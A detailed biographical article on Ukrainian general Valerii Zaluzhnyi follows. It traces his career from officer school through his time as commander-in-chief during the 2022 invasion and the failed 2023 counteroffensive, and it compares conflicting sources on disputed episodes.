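# Valerii Zaluzhnyi: army officer, commander-in-chief of Ukraine and ambassador to the United Kingdom

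## Education and army career to July 2021

Valerii Fedorovych Zaluzhnyi (born 8 July 1973) is a Ukrainian general and diplomat. He was commander-in-chief of Ukraine's Armed Forces from July 2021 to February 2024, including when Russia began its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. Since 2024 he has been Ukraine's ambassador to the United Kingdom. Kyiv Post wrote in a profile from his first year in command that mainly experts knew his name before the invasion. The war made him a national hero and later a possible candidate for president. Admirers credit him with a looser, more Western way of commanding troops, which they trace to the 24 years between his graduation from an officer school in Odesa and his appointment as commander-in-chief. Those years are poorly documented, and popular profiles tend to skip or exaggerate them.

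### The command he would inherit

The commander-in-chief is the professional head of Ukraine's armed forces. The defence minister nominates him, and the president, who is the Supreme Commander-in-Chief, appoints and dismisses him. The commander-in-chief carries out the minister's defence policy and reports to both the minister and the president. The General Staff plans and coordinates operations, and until March 2020 its chief was also commander-in-chief. President Volodymyr Zelensky then separated the two jobs and made Colonel General Ruslan Khomchak the first commander-in-chief under the new arrangement.

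The Defence Ministry's Order No. 141 of 29 March 2019 was meant to reorganise military command on the NATO model, and Zaluzhnyi (2025), in *On the Organisation of Command and Control in the Armed Forces*, counts himself among the main people who carried it out. The commanders of the services, such as the ground forces, would raise, equip and train units, while a separate Commander of the Joint Forces would use them in battle. By his account, the reform was complete at the top by July 2021 but had barely begun in the operational commands, the four regional army headquarters (North, South, East and West) that each control several brigades of a few thousand soldiers. These commands still had to train troops and plan battles at the same time. He also concedes that the NATO model was based on coalition expeditions, which are a poor guide to fighting along an extended front.

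The relationship between the defence minister and the army is the weak point in this system. Trouble between them led to Khomchak's dismissal in 2021, and both posts were in upheaval again five years later. Jędrysiak and Sienicki (2026), in *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine*, describe how Zelensky dismissed General Oleksandr Syrskyi, Zaluzhnyi's successor, days after the defence minister's removal had brought thousands of protesters onto the streets.

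Most of the officers in this report learned their trade in the Donbas war. Russia annexed Crimea in early 2014. That April, fighting broke out in the eastern regions of Donetsk and Luhansk between Ukrainian forces and separatists backed by Russia, which at times sent its own regular troops. Kyiv put the war's death toll at 14,000 by July 2021, according to Reuters' *Ukrainian president fires head of the armed forces, citing disputes* (2021).

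### Schooling and peacetime posts

Zaluzhnyi grew up in a garrison in Novohrad-Volynskyi, now Zviahel, in the Zhytomyr region, where his father was a Soviet officer. Euromaidan Press' *"Iron General" Zaluzhnyi turns 50* reports that he told his teacher at his first lesson that he would be a soldier. But he told Shuster and Bergengruen (2022), for their TIME profile *Inside the Ukrainian Counterstrike That Turned the Tide of the War*, that he had dreamed of becoming a comedian.

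In 1989 he entered the town's machine-building technical school. Ukranews' *Zaluzhnyi Valerii* gives 1993 as the year he finished, while other biographies give 1991. The CV in 2B Security Forum's *General Valerii Zaluzhnyi* omits the school and begins with the Odesa Institute of Land Forces, from which he graduated with honours in 1997. Whichever date is right, he started his officer training after Ukraine became independent, so he never served in the Soviet army.

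From 1997 to 2005 he rose from commanding a platoon of a few dozen soldiers to commanding a company and then a battalion of several hundred. Some of these were teaching posts, with a training platoon and a company of cadets. He then spent two years at the National Defence Academy studying the use of mechanised and tank units, and graduated in 2007 with a gold medal. The army made him chief of staff and first deputy commander of the 24th Mechanised Brigade at Yavoriv, in the Lviv region, where he ran the headquarters and stood in for the commander. He commanded the 51st Brigade from 2009 to 2012.

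He then returned to study and graduated in 2014 from the National Defence University, which prepares officers for the highest commands. As the best graduate at that level, he received a sword awarded in the name of the British Queen. He was 41 that July and had never been in a war. "I had no idea what war really was in 2014," he told The Economist years later, as quoted by Kyiv Post.

### Donbas, 2014 to 2017

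The CV lists only the degree between 2012 and 2015, omitting his first months at war. According to Berezina's *'Iron General' of Ukraine's resistance*, he became deputy commander of Sector C, one of the army's zones along the front in the Donetsk region, in July 2014. BBC's *Valerii Zaluzhnyi, the man behind Ukraine's counter-offensive* also describes him as deputy commander of one area of the east.

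Sector C included Debaltseve, a railway hub that Russian and separatist forces surrounded on three sides and attacked in January and February 2015. The attacks continued after the parties signed a ceasefire at Minsk, and the Ukrainians withdrew on 18 February. According to official figures in prm.ua's *"Peace without victory is just preparation for a new war," Zaluzhny said* (2026), the Ukrainian army had 136 soldiers killed and 331 wounded over the whole defence. One of the brigade commanders there, Serhii Shaptala, later became Zaluzhnyi's chief of the General Staff. On the anniversary in 2026, Zaluzhnyi called the battle a lesson that peace without victory is "just time", which may only help prepare the next war.

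His own role in the battle is unclear. Berezina writes that he commanded a battalion near Debaltseve, which would be a strange job for an officer who had already led a brigade and was by then deputy commander of a sector. Berezina and Ukranews both say he later led almost all the groupings that the army formed in Donbas, but neither gives names or dates. Kyiv Post describes him as deputy commander of all the forces fighting the separatists in 2014. It also quotes Dan Rice, an American who advised him, as saying that Zaluzhnyi "set in motion, starting in 2014" a change in how the whole army develops its leaders. He may well have trained the officers around him differently, as the BBC's interviews with his colleagues suggest, but a deputy sector commander did not have the power to reform the whole army.

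The record is clearer for the next two years. The CV lists him in 2015–16 as head of combat training and a deputy commander in Operational Command East, and in 2016–17 as deputy commander of Operational Command South. Reporters' *Get Ready to Fight* (2023) describes an episode from the spring of 2016, when the 53rd Brigade returned from six months at the front to a training ground where the tents stood in rain and mud. The soldiers complained, nobody listened, and they began to plan a march on Kyiv. The army sent a commission of senior officers, which by custom meant a search for culprits. Zaluzhnyi, then a colonel, apologised to the men, and the camp became livable after his visit. The story comes from Andriy Rymaruk, then a reconnaissance sergeant in the brigade, who plainly likes Zaluzhnyi and told it to a colleague from an army charity, but it is a first-hand account of a specific event.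 It also helps explain Zaluzhnyi's radio callsign, "Volunteer", which he already had as an officer with a reputation for helping.

### The Joint Forces and a detention in Brussels

In 2017 Zaluzhnyi became chief of staff and first deputy commander of Operational Command West, and he was promoted to major general that August. A year later he was back in Donbas, where the government had renamed its campaign the Joint Forces Operation and Serhii Naiev was in command. Reporters found Zaluzhnyi serving as Naiev's deputy and chief of staff in the summer of 2018. He took other officers' briefings by radio and corded telephone in a small office with a bunk in the next room. Sources differ on his exact title. The CV lists him as "First Deputy Chief" of the Joint Operational Staff for 2018–19, while *Valerii Zaluzhnyi*, a biography from the research institute ICDS, lists him as chief of that staff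 and first deputy commander of the operation.

Shuster and Bergengruen write that Zaluzhnyi was acting commander in the war zone when Zelensky took office in 2019, and had to brief the new president. Zaluzhnyi did not try to teach Zelensky tactics. He thought a president needed to understand military affairs no more than medicine or bridge building, and was surprised that Zelensky seemed to agree.

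The same year he flew to Brussels to meet NATO colleagues. By his own account, which he later gave to The Washington Post and Ukrainska Pravda (2023) relays, police surrounded him as he stepped off the plane, ordered him at gunpoint to lie face down and handcuffed him. He said Russia had put him on Interpol's wanted list without his knowledge, and that he had just enough roaming minutes left to call Ukraine's ambassador to NATO, who helped get him released. He says the episode made him take up international relations and law. In December 2020 he completed a master's degree in international relations at Ostroh Academy, with a thesis comparing the Ukrainian and American military structures.

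### Operational Command North

From December 2019, Zaluzhnyi commanded Operational Command North, his first independent command above a brigade. In an interview that the Defence Ministry published in 2020, he said that sergeants should be real deputies to their officers instead of "scapegoats", and that there was no going back to "the army of 2013".

Zaluzhnyi particularly remembered two exercises from this period. At one, in 2020, a test of the American Javelin anti-tank missile failed while President Zelensky watched, and Zaluzhnyi assumed that the president's office would remember him as "the loser with the faulty Javelins". At the other, in May 2021, his staff worked with a mechanised brigade and used equipment that volunteers had paid for. They tried to link reconnaissance, command and artillery fire in a single system, so that everyone had the same picture of the battlefield. His subordinates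 joked that the key technical component was office tape. He says other commanders were interested, but the official response was to ask what kind of "cartoons" he was showing. The May 2021 exercise is the best evidence that he was experimenting with command before his appointment, as well as talking about it, although the account is his own and dates from 2025.

### Appointment

On 27 July 2021 Zelensky dismissed Khomchak and appointed Zaluzhnyi. The public explanation concerned relations between the defence ministry and the armed forces more than Zaluzhnyi himself. In RFE/RL's *Zelenskiy Fires Military Chief To Curb 'Conflicts'*, the president's spokesman praises Khomchak's patriotism and professionalism but says Zelensky wanted "synergy" between the two and saw conflicts instead. The official announcement, President of Ukraine's *The defense sphere must function steadily, in a coordinated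 manner* (2021), refers to ending "misunderstandings between the leaders" and reports Khomchak's move to a senior post on the National Security and Defence Council.

Zaluzhnyi was drinking a beer at his wife's birthday party when he learned by phone that he was to be commander-in-chief. He answered "What do you mean?" and later compared the news to a knockout punch. He was a major general leading one regional command, and the new job put him in charge of about 250,000 troops and several officers senior to him. Many had expected it to go to Syrskyi, who had led the ground forces since 2019. Shuster and Bergengruen report that the choice seemed rash to some, since Zaluzhnyi had a reputation for ambition but also for clowning around with his soldiers. They attribute the appointment to Zelensky's habit of promoting people he got on with, whatever their rank. Andriy Yermak, the president's chief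 of staff, said he had described Zaluzhnyi as "a fairly professional, smart person" and that Zelensky made the decision.

Zaluzhnyi never wore a Soviet uniform, a fact that profiles of the new commander-in-chief emphasised and that sets him apart from many older generals. But Soviet and Russian military thinking still shaped his education. He writes that the army he joined was still "fully Soviet" in structure and spirit, and the BBC notes that his college textbooks may have dated from Soviet times. He told TIME that he was raised on Russian military doctrine and had read everything by Valery Gerasimov, the head of Russia's armed forces, whose collected works he kept in his office. He did, however, reject the Soviet habit of reserving every decision for senior commanders.

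### Aims and first orders

He set out his programme on 31 July, when he introduced Shaptala and other new senior officers. He said the course towards NATO standards "remains irreversible", but the change had to begin with how officers treated their subordinates (Ukrinform, *New commander-in-chief names priorities for Army development*). The tasks he listed mostly continued existing work: finishing the command reform, adopting allied procedures, teaching soldiers English and developing the sergeant corps. He also promised better social protection for soldiers and their families, which was pressing because the army was losing people. Vorobiov (2021), in *While Zelenskyy Promises Peace, Ukraine's Army Faces Serious Challenges*, cites reports that some 77,000 contract soldiers resigned between 2018 and 2020.

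His best-known early order concerned return fire. Under ceasefire rules in force since July 2020, troops in Donbas could answer an attack only on a commander's direct order. In February 2021 Zelensky said that units were allowed to respond in proportion. Vorobiov, who visited the front that month, found that many commanders still hesitated because troops had to prove after any exchange of fire that they had not shot first, and a reprimand could end a career. In late September Zaluzhnyi issued a directive that let commanders on the spot decide whether to return fire, using any available weapon, according to *Ukraine's top military commander lifts all restrictions on return fire in Donbass*, a report by the Russian state agency TASS that quotes the Ukrainian outlet Babel. "We also needed to show our teeth," Zaluzhnyi said of it a year later. Since the president had already allowed return fire,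 the directive's main effect was probably to assure officers that the high command would support them.

The same directive freed the troops from unnecessary paperwork. One officer whom Vorobiov cited counted 3,853 incoming telegrams, instructions and other documents in 2020, more than ten a day. Soldiers at the front joked that they served in a "paper army".

That autumn an oversight body sent Zaluzhnyi an official warning and demanded that the military immediately stop using Kropyva, a Ukrainian battlefield-mapping program. He ignored the warning.

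## Commander-in-chief during the 2022 invasion

In the autumn of 2021 Russia massed troops near Ukraine for the second time that year, and Zaluzhnyi told the armed forces to prepare for war. The most detailed account of what followed is an admiring 2024 book by his communications adviser, Liudmyla Dolhanovska, which Korotunenko summarises in *How did Ukraine prepare for war with Russia?* Zaluzhnyi stopped rotating troops through Donbas so that no part of the front would be empty during a handover, and ordered aircraft and air-defence units to keep changing position. On 15 October the National Security and Defence Council, which the president chairs, approved a national defence plan that the General Staff had worked on for almost two years.

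About a month before the invasion, Zaluzhnyi moved into premises near the General Staff building in Kyiv. According to Reporters, he told his assistants in January 2022, "Not all of us believe that the Russians will attack, but I do."

### The February exercises

On 8 or 9 February (accounts differ) the armed forces began a command exercise known in English as Snowstorm 2022, whose scenarios included an attack on Kyiv. The General Staff used the exercise as cover to move troops towards the most likely lines of attack and to prepare the defence of the capital and other cities.

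*The day before the war*, Korotunenko's reconstruction drawn from three books by Western journalists, describes Zaluzhnyi shouting for an hour at a General Staff meeting after the first simulated Russian attacks exposed serious gaps in the defence. The army was short of ammunition, fuel and body armour. It had about 110,000 soldiers at the front or on the move, for a front that could stretch to 2,500 kilometres.

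Zaluzhnyi told very few people his plans. On 16 February he showed Zelensky round a training ground in the Rivne region but kept the details of his strategy to himself for fear of leaks. When General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, asked for the Ukrainian plan, Zaluzhnyi gave him a false one.

The best source on what the army had done by 24 February is *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Two of its four authors took part in Ukrainian decision-making during the war, and they worked from General Staff data that they could not publish. They call the study testimony rather than scholarship, so its admissions of Ukrainian failure are more convincing than its praise.

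By their account, the army began dispersing ammunition from its main arsenals a week before the invasion and sped up in the last 72 hours, but it dispersed aircraft and air defences only hours before the first strikes. Mykola Oleshchuk, the Air Force commander, told RBC-Ukraine that he sent up all his military aircraft at 3:50 that morning. Oleksii Reznikov, then defence minister, says that he and Zaluzhnyi took responsibility for prolonging the exercises, so the barracks were empty when the missiles came (in Kurs' *Former Defense Minister Reznikov explains the calming rhetoric of the authorities*).

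The dispersal worked. In the first 48 hours Russia struck about 75% of Ukraine's stationary air-defence sites but only about 10% of the mobile ones. However, dispersal also left the surviving units scattered and poorly coordinated for the first day, and in the opening phase Ukraine shot down only 12–18% of incoming cruise missiles.

### The dispute over readiness

Zaluzhnyi's side holds that the soldiers prepared while the politicians held them back. Dolhanovska writes that Russia captured so much land partly because the country's leaders failed to make the right decisions before the invasion. Shaun Walker's investigation of the pre-war intelligence, published in The Guardian in February 2026, broadly supports Zaluzhnyi. Walker credits military leaders who prepared behind Zelensky's back, and reports that Zaluzhnyi had no legal authority to redeploy troops before martial law.

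Ukrainska Pravda's *The three longest days of February* (2022), a reconstruction based on more than 30 interviews, describes Zaluzhnyi and Reznikov telling the Security Council on 23 February that a state of emergency might not be enough. They proposed immediate martial law in two or three eastern regions. Most of those present feared that this would give Moscow a pretext, because Russian propaganda had been predicting a Ukrainian attack in Donbas for weeks. Oleksii Danilov, the council's secretary, gave the same reason in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war began at 3:40 a.m.* (2022), two months into the war. The council chose a state of emergency, which the official announcement says did not cover the Donetsk and Luhansk regions.

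In its defence, the presidency says it stayed calm in public to prevent panic and capital flight, and let the preparations go ahead. Danilov points to the territorial defence battalions that the state began forming under a law in force from 1 January. Ukrainska Pravda concluded that Zelensky "could not have been unaware" of such large troop movements, though he may not have known what they meant as a whole. In Meduza's *This was Russia today* (2026), the Kyiv political analyst Volodymyr Fesenko rejects the story of a president in denial and a general preparing alone. He says the lack of martial law did not stop the army from redeploying.

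Fesenko is at least partly right on that last point. The exercises had already given the army a way to move tens of thousands of soldiers. Zabrodskyi and colleagues also write that the order to shift forces towards Kyiv went out about seven hours before the invasion, which puts it on the evening of 23 February, before martial law. The order came so late mainly because Ukraine's commanders had expected the main attack elsewhere.

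Until the last days, Ukrainian intelligence expected the Russian attack in Donbas. The army kept more than ten brigades there, about half of its manoeuvre forces, compared with one manoeuvre brigade and two artillery brigades in Kyiv. It had no major formation on the route from the Belarusian city of Gomel to the capital. Zaluzhnyi's proposal for martial law concerned the east. Yet in mid-January William Burns, the director of the CIA, had warned Zelensky that Russian troops would come from Belarus and seize the airport at Hostomel, outside Kyiv.

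The Ukrainians had reasons to doubt this. The Russian force north of Kyiv looked too small to take the city, and intercepted messages showed that its soldiers did not believe they were going to war, because their commanders had not told them. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, later explained that the Americans were listening to the top of the Russian system and the Ukrainians to the bottom. On 22 February, Budanov told party leaders that Kyiv, Kharkiv and Kherson were under threat. Zaluzhnyi told the same meeting that the army was preparing for every scenario.

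Zelensky bears some of the blame for the missing troops, but not all of it. Only the political leadership could order full mobilisation, and it judged the economic cost too high when Russia could keep up the threat for months. Zaluzhnyi was responsible for the military decision of how to distribute the available brigades.

### The loss of the south

The southern front is the weakest part of his record. Russian troops came out of Crimea on 24 February, took Melitopol and Kherson with little fighting, and advanced towards Mariupol. *"I only had one brigade"* (Martyniuk and Shandra, 2023) puts the Ukrainian force facing Crimea at 1,500 soldiers and the invading force at 20,000. Zabrodskyi and colleagues confirm that no major unit guarded the approach, although the national defence plan required one. The late transfers towards Kyiv left even fewer troops on the coast.

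Public anger has focused on the bridges. Sappers had mined the crossings at Chonhar, one of the two road and rail links between Crimea and the mainland, but they were still intact when Russian troops drove across. Fornusek (2023) reports in *General: Some bridges in south were not mined* that Major General Andrii Sokolov, who commanded in the south, said nobody had mined the bridges over the Dnipro at Kherson and Nova Kakhovka. Many Ukrainians suspected that someone had deliberately removed the Chonhar charges. The General Staff called this a rumour and said the bridge was mined but the enemy was 15 times stronger, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian marine tells his story of trying to blow up bridges* (2023). The newspaper's law-enforcement sources also knew of no evidence that anyone had cleared the mines.

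The State Bureau of Investigation and the SBU have been investigating since April 2022. They questioned Ivan Sestryvatovskyi, the marine assigned to blow up the Chonhar bridges, only after journalists had interviewed him. In 2023 Ukrainska Pravda named Sokolov and Serhii Naiev, Zaluzhnyi's old superior in Donbas and by then his subordinate, as the likely central figures. It added that both agencies answer to the president's office, which has its own interest in who is blamed. *Occupation of Southern Ukraine*, published by 112.ua, reports that after three years the bureau had questioned more than 500 people and suspected nobody of treason. Ordinary negligence, or a gamble on Donbas that left nothing for Crimea, remains a more likely explanation.

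### Command and the defence of Kyiv

Zaluzhnyi held few formal meetings. Any brigade commander could call or write to him directly, Dolhanovska says, and he hated it when subordinates tried to pass their responsibility up to him. He applied the same rule to himself, telling Zelensky how operations were going but not asking him to share the responsibility for them. He meant this as professionalism, but Zelensky, who as president was also Supreme Commander-in-Chief, could easily have felt shut out.

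Colonel Oleksii Noskov, one of Zaluzhnyi's aides, told reporters that Zaluzhnyi did not sleep for the first three days of the invasion and never left his map and telephones for more than ten minutes. Noskov also described the fight for the Hostomel airport, where Russian paratroopers had landed by helicopter. The Ukrainian gunners had nobody who could see where their shells fell, so Noskov and the other officers in the room messaged everyone they knew around Kyiv. Within five minutes they had found a civilian named Ruslan, and Zaluzhnyi agreed to let him direct the artillery by voice message. Russian ground troops took the airfield the next day, but the Russians never managed to fly in the force that was supposed to seize the capital.

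Syrskyi led the defence of Kyiv. North of the city, the Russians outnumbered the Ukrainians twelve to one. The high command sent a large part of its special forces to the Gomel route, called up reservists, and formed infantry battalions from cadets and their teachers. Engineers used dams on the Irpin to raise the river by 50 to 70 centimetres, which made a small river a serious obstacle.

Artillery did most of the killing. RUSI attributes the failure of the Russian advance to massed fire from two artillery brigades, though popular accounts tend to credit Western anti-tank missiles. In early February, Ukraine had about 950 launchers for anti-tank guided missiles, of which only about 150 were American Javelins. Kropyva, the mapping program that Zaluzhnyi had refused to give up, had cut by 90% the time gunners needed to return fire. He deserves credit for keeping it, though the army had adopted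 it years before he took command.

Russian mistakes probably mattered more than any single Ukrainian decision. Most Russian units got their orders only 24 hours before the invasion. They drove in marching columns, with maps so old that whole towns were missing, and many soldiers arrived with unloaded weapons. They had no alternative when the plan failed. Zabrodskyi and colleagues believe the Russians had the means to push through the small units in front of them, and that on the second day Ukrainian commanders were very anxious about whether they could stop the advance. *Russia's Ill-Fated Invasion of Ukraine*, by the American think tank CSIS, also puts poor planning, logistics and readiness first.

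Ukrainian units that the Russians had bypassed or cut off kept fighting, often without instructions. The 1st Tank Brigade, surrounded near Chernihiv, fought Russian columns in the forest at ranges of 100 to 200 metres, where its older tanks were not at a disadvantage. Admirers credit Zaluzhnyi's willingness to delegate. He did encourage such initiative, but he had been in charge for only seven months, and many of these soldiers had been preparing for this fight for eight years.

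Zelensky promoted Zaluzhnyi to full general in early March, while the battle for Kyiv was still undecided. By 2 April the Russians had left the Kyiv region. A year later Zaluzhnyi said the plan had been to inflict the heaviest possible losses quickly, so that Russia would give up on most of the country, and that no other plan could have worked (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Commander-in-Chief explains how military leadership prepared for Russia's invasion* (2023)). His account fits what happened around Kyiv, but it fits the south much less well.

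### Kharkiv and Kherson

Ukraine entered the war with enough artillery ammunition for just over six weeks of heavy fighting. By June, Russia was firing ten shells for every one Ukraine fired in Donbas, and the Ukrainian army was slowly giving ground. Western help had made little difference in the first battles, but the army could no longer continue without it. Ukraine recovered the initiative only when long-range Western rockets began to threaten Russian supply lines.

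In July the General Staff presented the British and American staffs with a plan to liberate the whole country in phases, then had to scale it back to match the artillery and armour that the allies could supply. Two offensives followed. The first opened in the Kherson region on 29 August and drew Russian attention south. The second began on 6 September, when troops under Syrskyi broke through thin Russian lines in the Kharkiv region. By 10 September they had reached Kupiansk and Izium, the hubs that supplied the Russian front there. On 12 September Zelensky said that Ukraine had regained more than 6,000 square kilometres in the east and south since the start of the month.

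Syrskyi has the strongest personal claim to credit for Kharkiv and Kyiv because he commanded both operations. Zaluzhnyi was responsible for the overall plan and for dividing scarce troops and shells between two fronts. He liked to say that an army should advance "not where it is possible, but where it is necessary". Kharkiv looks more like an advance where it was possible, because the Russians had left too few soldiers there.

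The Kherson offensive was slower. The Ukrainians cut the bridges and roads supplying the Russian force on the west bank of the Dnipro until Moscow decided it could not hold on (Global Rift's *How Ukraine Took Back Kherson* (2026)). Russia announced its withdrawal on 9 November, and Ukrainian troops entered the city two days later without a street battle. It was the only regional capital Russia had captured since February. On the fourth anniversary, Zaluzhnyi credited Major General Andrii Kovalchuk, who had insisted on changing the approach to the offensive and later lost his post (Glavcom's *Залужний назвав генерала, чия тактика дозволила звільнити Херсон* (2026)). Zaluzhnyi's staff still considered Kherson a partial success, because the army lacked the shells and time to destroy the roughly 25,000 Russian soldiers on the west bank before they escaped.

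By then Zaluzhnyi was one of the most popular people in Ukraine. TIME put him on its 2022 list of the world's 100 most influential people, and in a January 2023 poll 87% of Ukrainians said they liked him and 4% said they did not. He gave almost no interviews. Dolhanovska says that the president's circle tracked his ratings jealously and that he kept quiet to avoid trouble. She also says that political interference in military planning began at the end of summer 2022, starting a quarrel over strategy that grew much worse in 2023.

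### The SBU at the command post

In February 2026 Zaluzhnyi told the Associated Press about a confrontation that neither side had made public. One evening in mid-September 2022, during the Kharkiv offensive, he returned to his office from a tense meeting at Zelensky's headquarters. A few hours later dozens of SBU officers arrived to search the office. According to Romanenko, in *Former Ukrainian commander-in-chief recounts 2022 raid of his HQs by security officers*, more than a dozen British officers were there at the time.

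Zaluzhnyi says he refused to let them look at documents or computers. He telephoned Yermak, Zelensky's chief of staff, in front of them and said he would "repel this attack, because I know how to fight", and that he had already called reinforcements to the centre of Kyiv. He then rang Vasyl Maliuk, the head of the SBU, who said he knew nothing about it. Zaluzhnyi regards the visit as intimidation.

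The SBU denies that it carried out any search. In its fuller statement, which appears in Meduza's *Ukraine's ousted army chief told the Associated Press he blames Zelensky*, the agency says it was searching many addresses in an organised-crime case unrelated to Zaluzhnyi, and that one of them had recently become a concealed backup command post for him. It says Maliuk and Zaluzhnyi spoke "immediately and personally" and settled the matter.

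The Associated Press could not independently confirm the raid, but it obtained a court document showing that the SBU had applied two days earlier to search the address. The application identified the address as the site of a strip club allegedly run by a criminal organisation. Two employees said the club had left the building before the full-scale invasion (The Independent's *Zelensky's 'rival' reveals deep rift between them after army ousting and raid*).

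The two versions are closer than they first appear. Zaluzhnyi says that he stopped the officers from going through his papers, and the SBU would have had nothing to settle with him if nobody had come near the building. The motive remains in dispute. Zaluzhnyi says the agency could not have mistaken the country's main command centre for a strip club. If the post was a secret backup, a detective working from an old file could have made that mistake, but it is harder to explain why the officers did not leave as soon as they saw who was inside. Zelensky has not given his own version, telling AFP that it was "very inappropriate" to discuss such details during the war (RBC-Ukraine's *'Very inappropriate'* (2026)).

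### The Nord Stream allegations

On 26 September 2022, explosions badly damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. The Washington Post in 2023 and The Wall Street Journal in 2024 reported allegations that a Ukrainian team had carried out the sabotage and that Zaluzhnyi had overseen it. He denies any involvement, and no government has formally connected him with the attack. Sweden and Denmark closed their investigations in February 2024, but German prosecutors continued theirs. They suspect a Ukrainian, Serhii Kuznietsov, of coordinating the operation, and Italy extradited him to Germany in November 2025. Kuznietsov denies taking part.

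## The 2023 counteroffensive and his dismissal

By the time Ukrainian troops entered Kherson in November 2022, the General Staff had already outlined a much larger offensive. Ukraine's leaders believed that allies would keep sending weapons and ammunition only if they could see a way for the war to end well, so the army needed a plan it could show foreign governments.

In *Preliminary Lessons from Ukraine's Offensive Operations, 2022–23*, another RUSI study, Watling, Danylyuk and Reynolds (2024) give the fullest account of how that plan failed. They interviewed Ukrainian commanders throughout 2023 and used General Staff data. They admit that the study is not impartial and avoids assigning blame. By the time it appeared, Syrskyi was commander-in-chief, and his part in the failure is disputed.

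### The plan

The General Staff compared five directions of attack and chose the one from Orikhiv, in the Zaporizhzhia region, south through the town of Tokmak to Melitopol. Troops who reached Melitopol could cut the land route between Russia and Crimea. The plan called for 12 armoured and mechanised brigades. Three would tie down Russian forces in the east, three would breach the defences on a front of about 30 km, three would defeat the troops around Tokmak, and three would drive on to Melitopol. The plan allowed seven days to isolate Tokmak.

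The attack depended on speed. Russia had 105,000 troops available to defend this route, but a fast attack would have had to beat only about 30% of them before the rest arrived.

The planners had based the offensive on the Russian army of autumn 2022, which had about 200,000 troops in Ukraine. Mobilisation raised that to about 420,000 by June 2023. Russian engineers had also built three defensive lines in front of Tokmak. The Russians knew where the attack would come because of leaked American documents and months of public talk about a spring offensive.

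Ukraine spent the winter fighting for Bakhmut, a city in the Donetsk region, where about 10,000 of its soldiers were killed or severely wounded. Watling and colleagues think the army should have withdrawn in February 2023, once Russian artillery controlled the roads into the city. The government feared that a retreat would slow the delivery of Western tanks. In March, Zelensky said that both Zaluzhnyi and Syrskyi had advised him to hold the city. Many of the soldiers lost there were experienced and could have steadied the new brigades.

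### Who divided the forces?

In his February 2026 interview with the Associated Press, Zaluzhnyi said the offensive failed because Zelensky and other officials would not commit the resources it needed. He had wanted to gather the army into a "single fist" in the Zaporizhzhia region, but it was spread over a wide area. The Independent reported that two anonymous Western defence officials backed his account of how the operation departed from the plan.

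A New York Times reconstruction gave Zaluzhnyi considerable support a year earlier. According to Petrenko's (2025) summary of it, Zaluzhnyi assigned the main attack, on Melitopol, to General Oleksandr Tarnavskyi at a meeting of the president's wartime headquarters. General Yurii Sodol would advance towards Mariupol, and Syrskyi would make a supporting attack near Bakhmut. Syrskyi then said he wanted to retake Bakhmut and push on into the Luhansk region. Zelensky ordered Western weapons divided evenly between Syrskyi and Tarnavskyi. He also gave Syrskyi five of the newly trained brigades, which left seven for the south.

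Syrskyi rejects this, saying in an interview that "every officer and general who took part" knows it is untrue (quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Syrskyi explains why 2023 Bakhmut counteroffensive failed* (2025)). He says he attacked south of Bakhmut with two brigades and no additional ammunition, hoping to cut three roads that supplied about 20,000 Russian troops. Like Zaluzhnyi, he says he could have won with the troops the other general had. He believes that five brigades would have been enough to free both Bakhmut and neighbouring Soledar (LB.ua's *There was simply not enough strength and resources* (2025)).

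The two brigade counts may both be right, since Syrskyi counted the units that attacked and the Times counted new brigades assigned to his command. Syrskyi's claim about ammunition is harder to accept, because Watling and colleagues write that the ammunition sent east "certainly contributed" to the shortage of firepower in the south. But if three brigades were always meant for the east, Zelensky's decision took two from the southern attack, and the gap between seven and 12 overstates the change.

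The absence of experienced troops from the main attack may have mattered more. Syrskyi was supposed to send four veteran brigades to Europe for training, but he kept them for Bakhmut and told the Americans to "take all new guys" for Melitopol, according to Euromaidan Press' *Zaluzhnyi now blames Zelenskyy for the counteroffensive. He wasn't always so sure*. Most of the recruits who arrived in Germany were in their forties and fifties. The Kyiv Independent relays the same story from the Times, and RUSI independently reports that newly raised troops led the main attack while veterans held the line or fought on secondary fronts.

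Zaluzhnyi was partly responsible for the dispersal too. Major General Oleksandr Komarenko, who planned operations for Syrskyi's group of forces at the time, says the whole concept was Zaluzhnyi's and that the president approved it in early May. Syrskyi's troops were to attack first at Bakhmut, to mislead the Russians and hold them there, and Sodol's were to follow near Velyka Novosilka (RBC-Ukraine's *There will be something the enemy won't expect*). Komarenko has his own loyalties, but the American account supports him on this point. General Milley and other senior American officers had urged a single concentrated attack in Zaporizhzhia, while the Ukrainians planned to attack on three fronts, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Things didn't go according to plan, Ukraine's Commander-in-Chief had to change tactics* (2023).

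The Americans also complain that nobody told them about the new division of forces. Their own intelligence showed troops and ammunition moving the wrong way. At a hurried meeting on the Polish border, Zaluzhnyi then admitted to Generals Christopher Cavoli and Antonio Aguto that Ukraine would launch full attacks in three directions at once.

On this evidence, Zelensky made the decision that weakened the southern attack at Syrskyi's urging. "Wouldn't commit the resources" describes that decision poorly, because the resources went to another general. Zaluzhnyi's plan had three directions of attack, which made it easy for a supporting attack to grow into a rival one.

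### The attack

Ukraine began its diversionary attacks around Bakhmut in mid-May and the southern offensive in early June. The main assault was supposed to start at night, but Ukrainian units fired on one another and ran into their own army's obstacles, and the armoured companies set off in daylight, about three hours after the opening bombardment.

One company after another then got stuck in the minefields. Engineers fired explosive lines to blow a lane through a minefield, but often the lane did not reach the far side. Russian missiles or mines stopped the leading vehicle. The lane was too narrow to turn in, so the vehicles behind either sat still or drove onto mines, and Russian artillery shelled the whole group. The corps that led the attack had ten demining vehicles, which overheated if they ploughed for long.

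In the opening days of the counteroffensive, the army lost more than 20 American Bradley fighting vehicles and six German-made Leopard tanks. After four days Zaluzhnyi halted the armoured assaults and sent infantry forward on foot. The Americans thought he had given up too early. The losses in the minefields suggest that he was right to stop sending vehicles through them, but the infantry attacks were too slow for the plan.

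The infantry took some positions but then had to resupply them through the few cleared lanes, under fire from drones, tanks and helicopters. By late June the commanders had paused to argue about what to do next. The forces meant to seize Tokmak had gone into battle piecemeal, some of them at Bakhmut and Velyka Novosilka. The choice in July was between stopping and using up the last reserve, which was meant to exploit a breakthrough that had not yet happened. Stopping seemed politically unacceptable, so the reserve went in, and the objective shrank from Melitopol to Tokmak.

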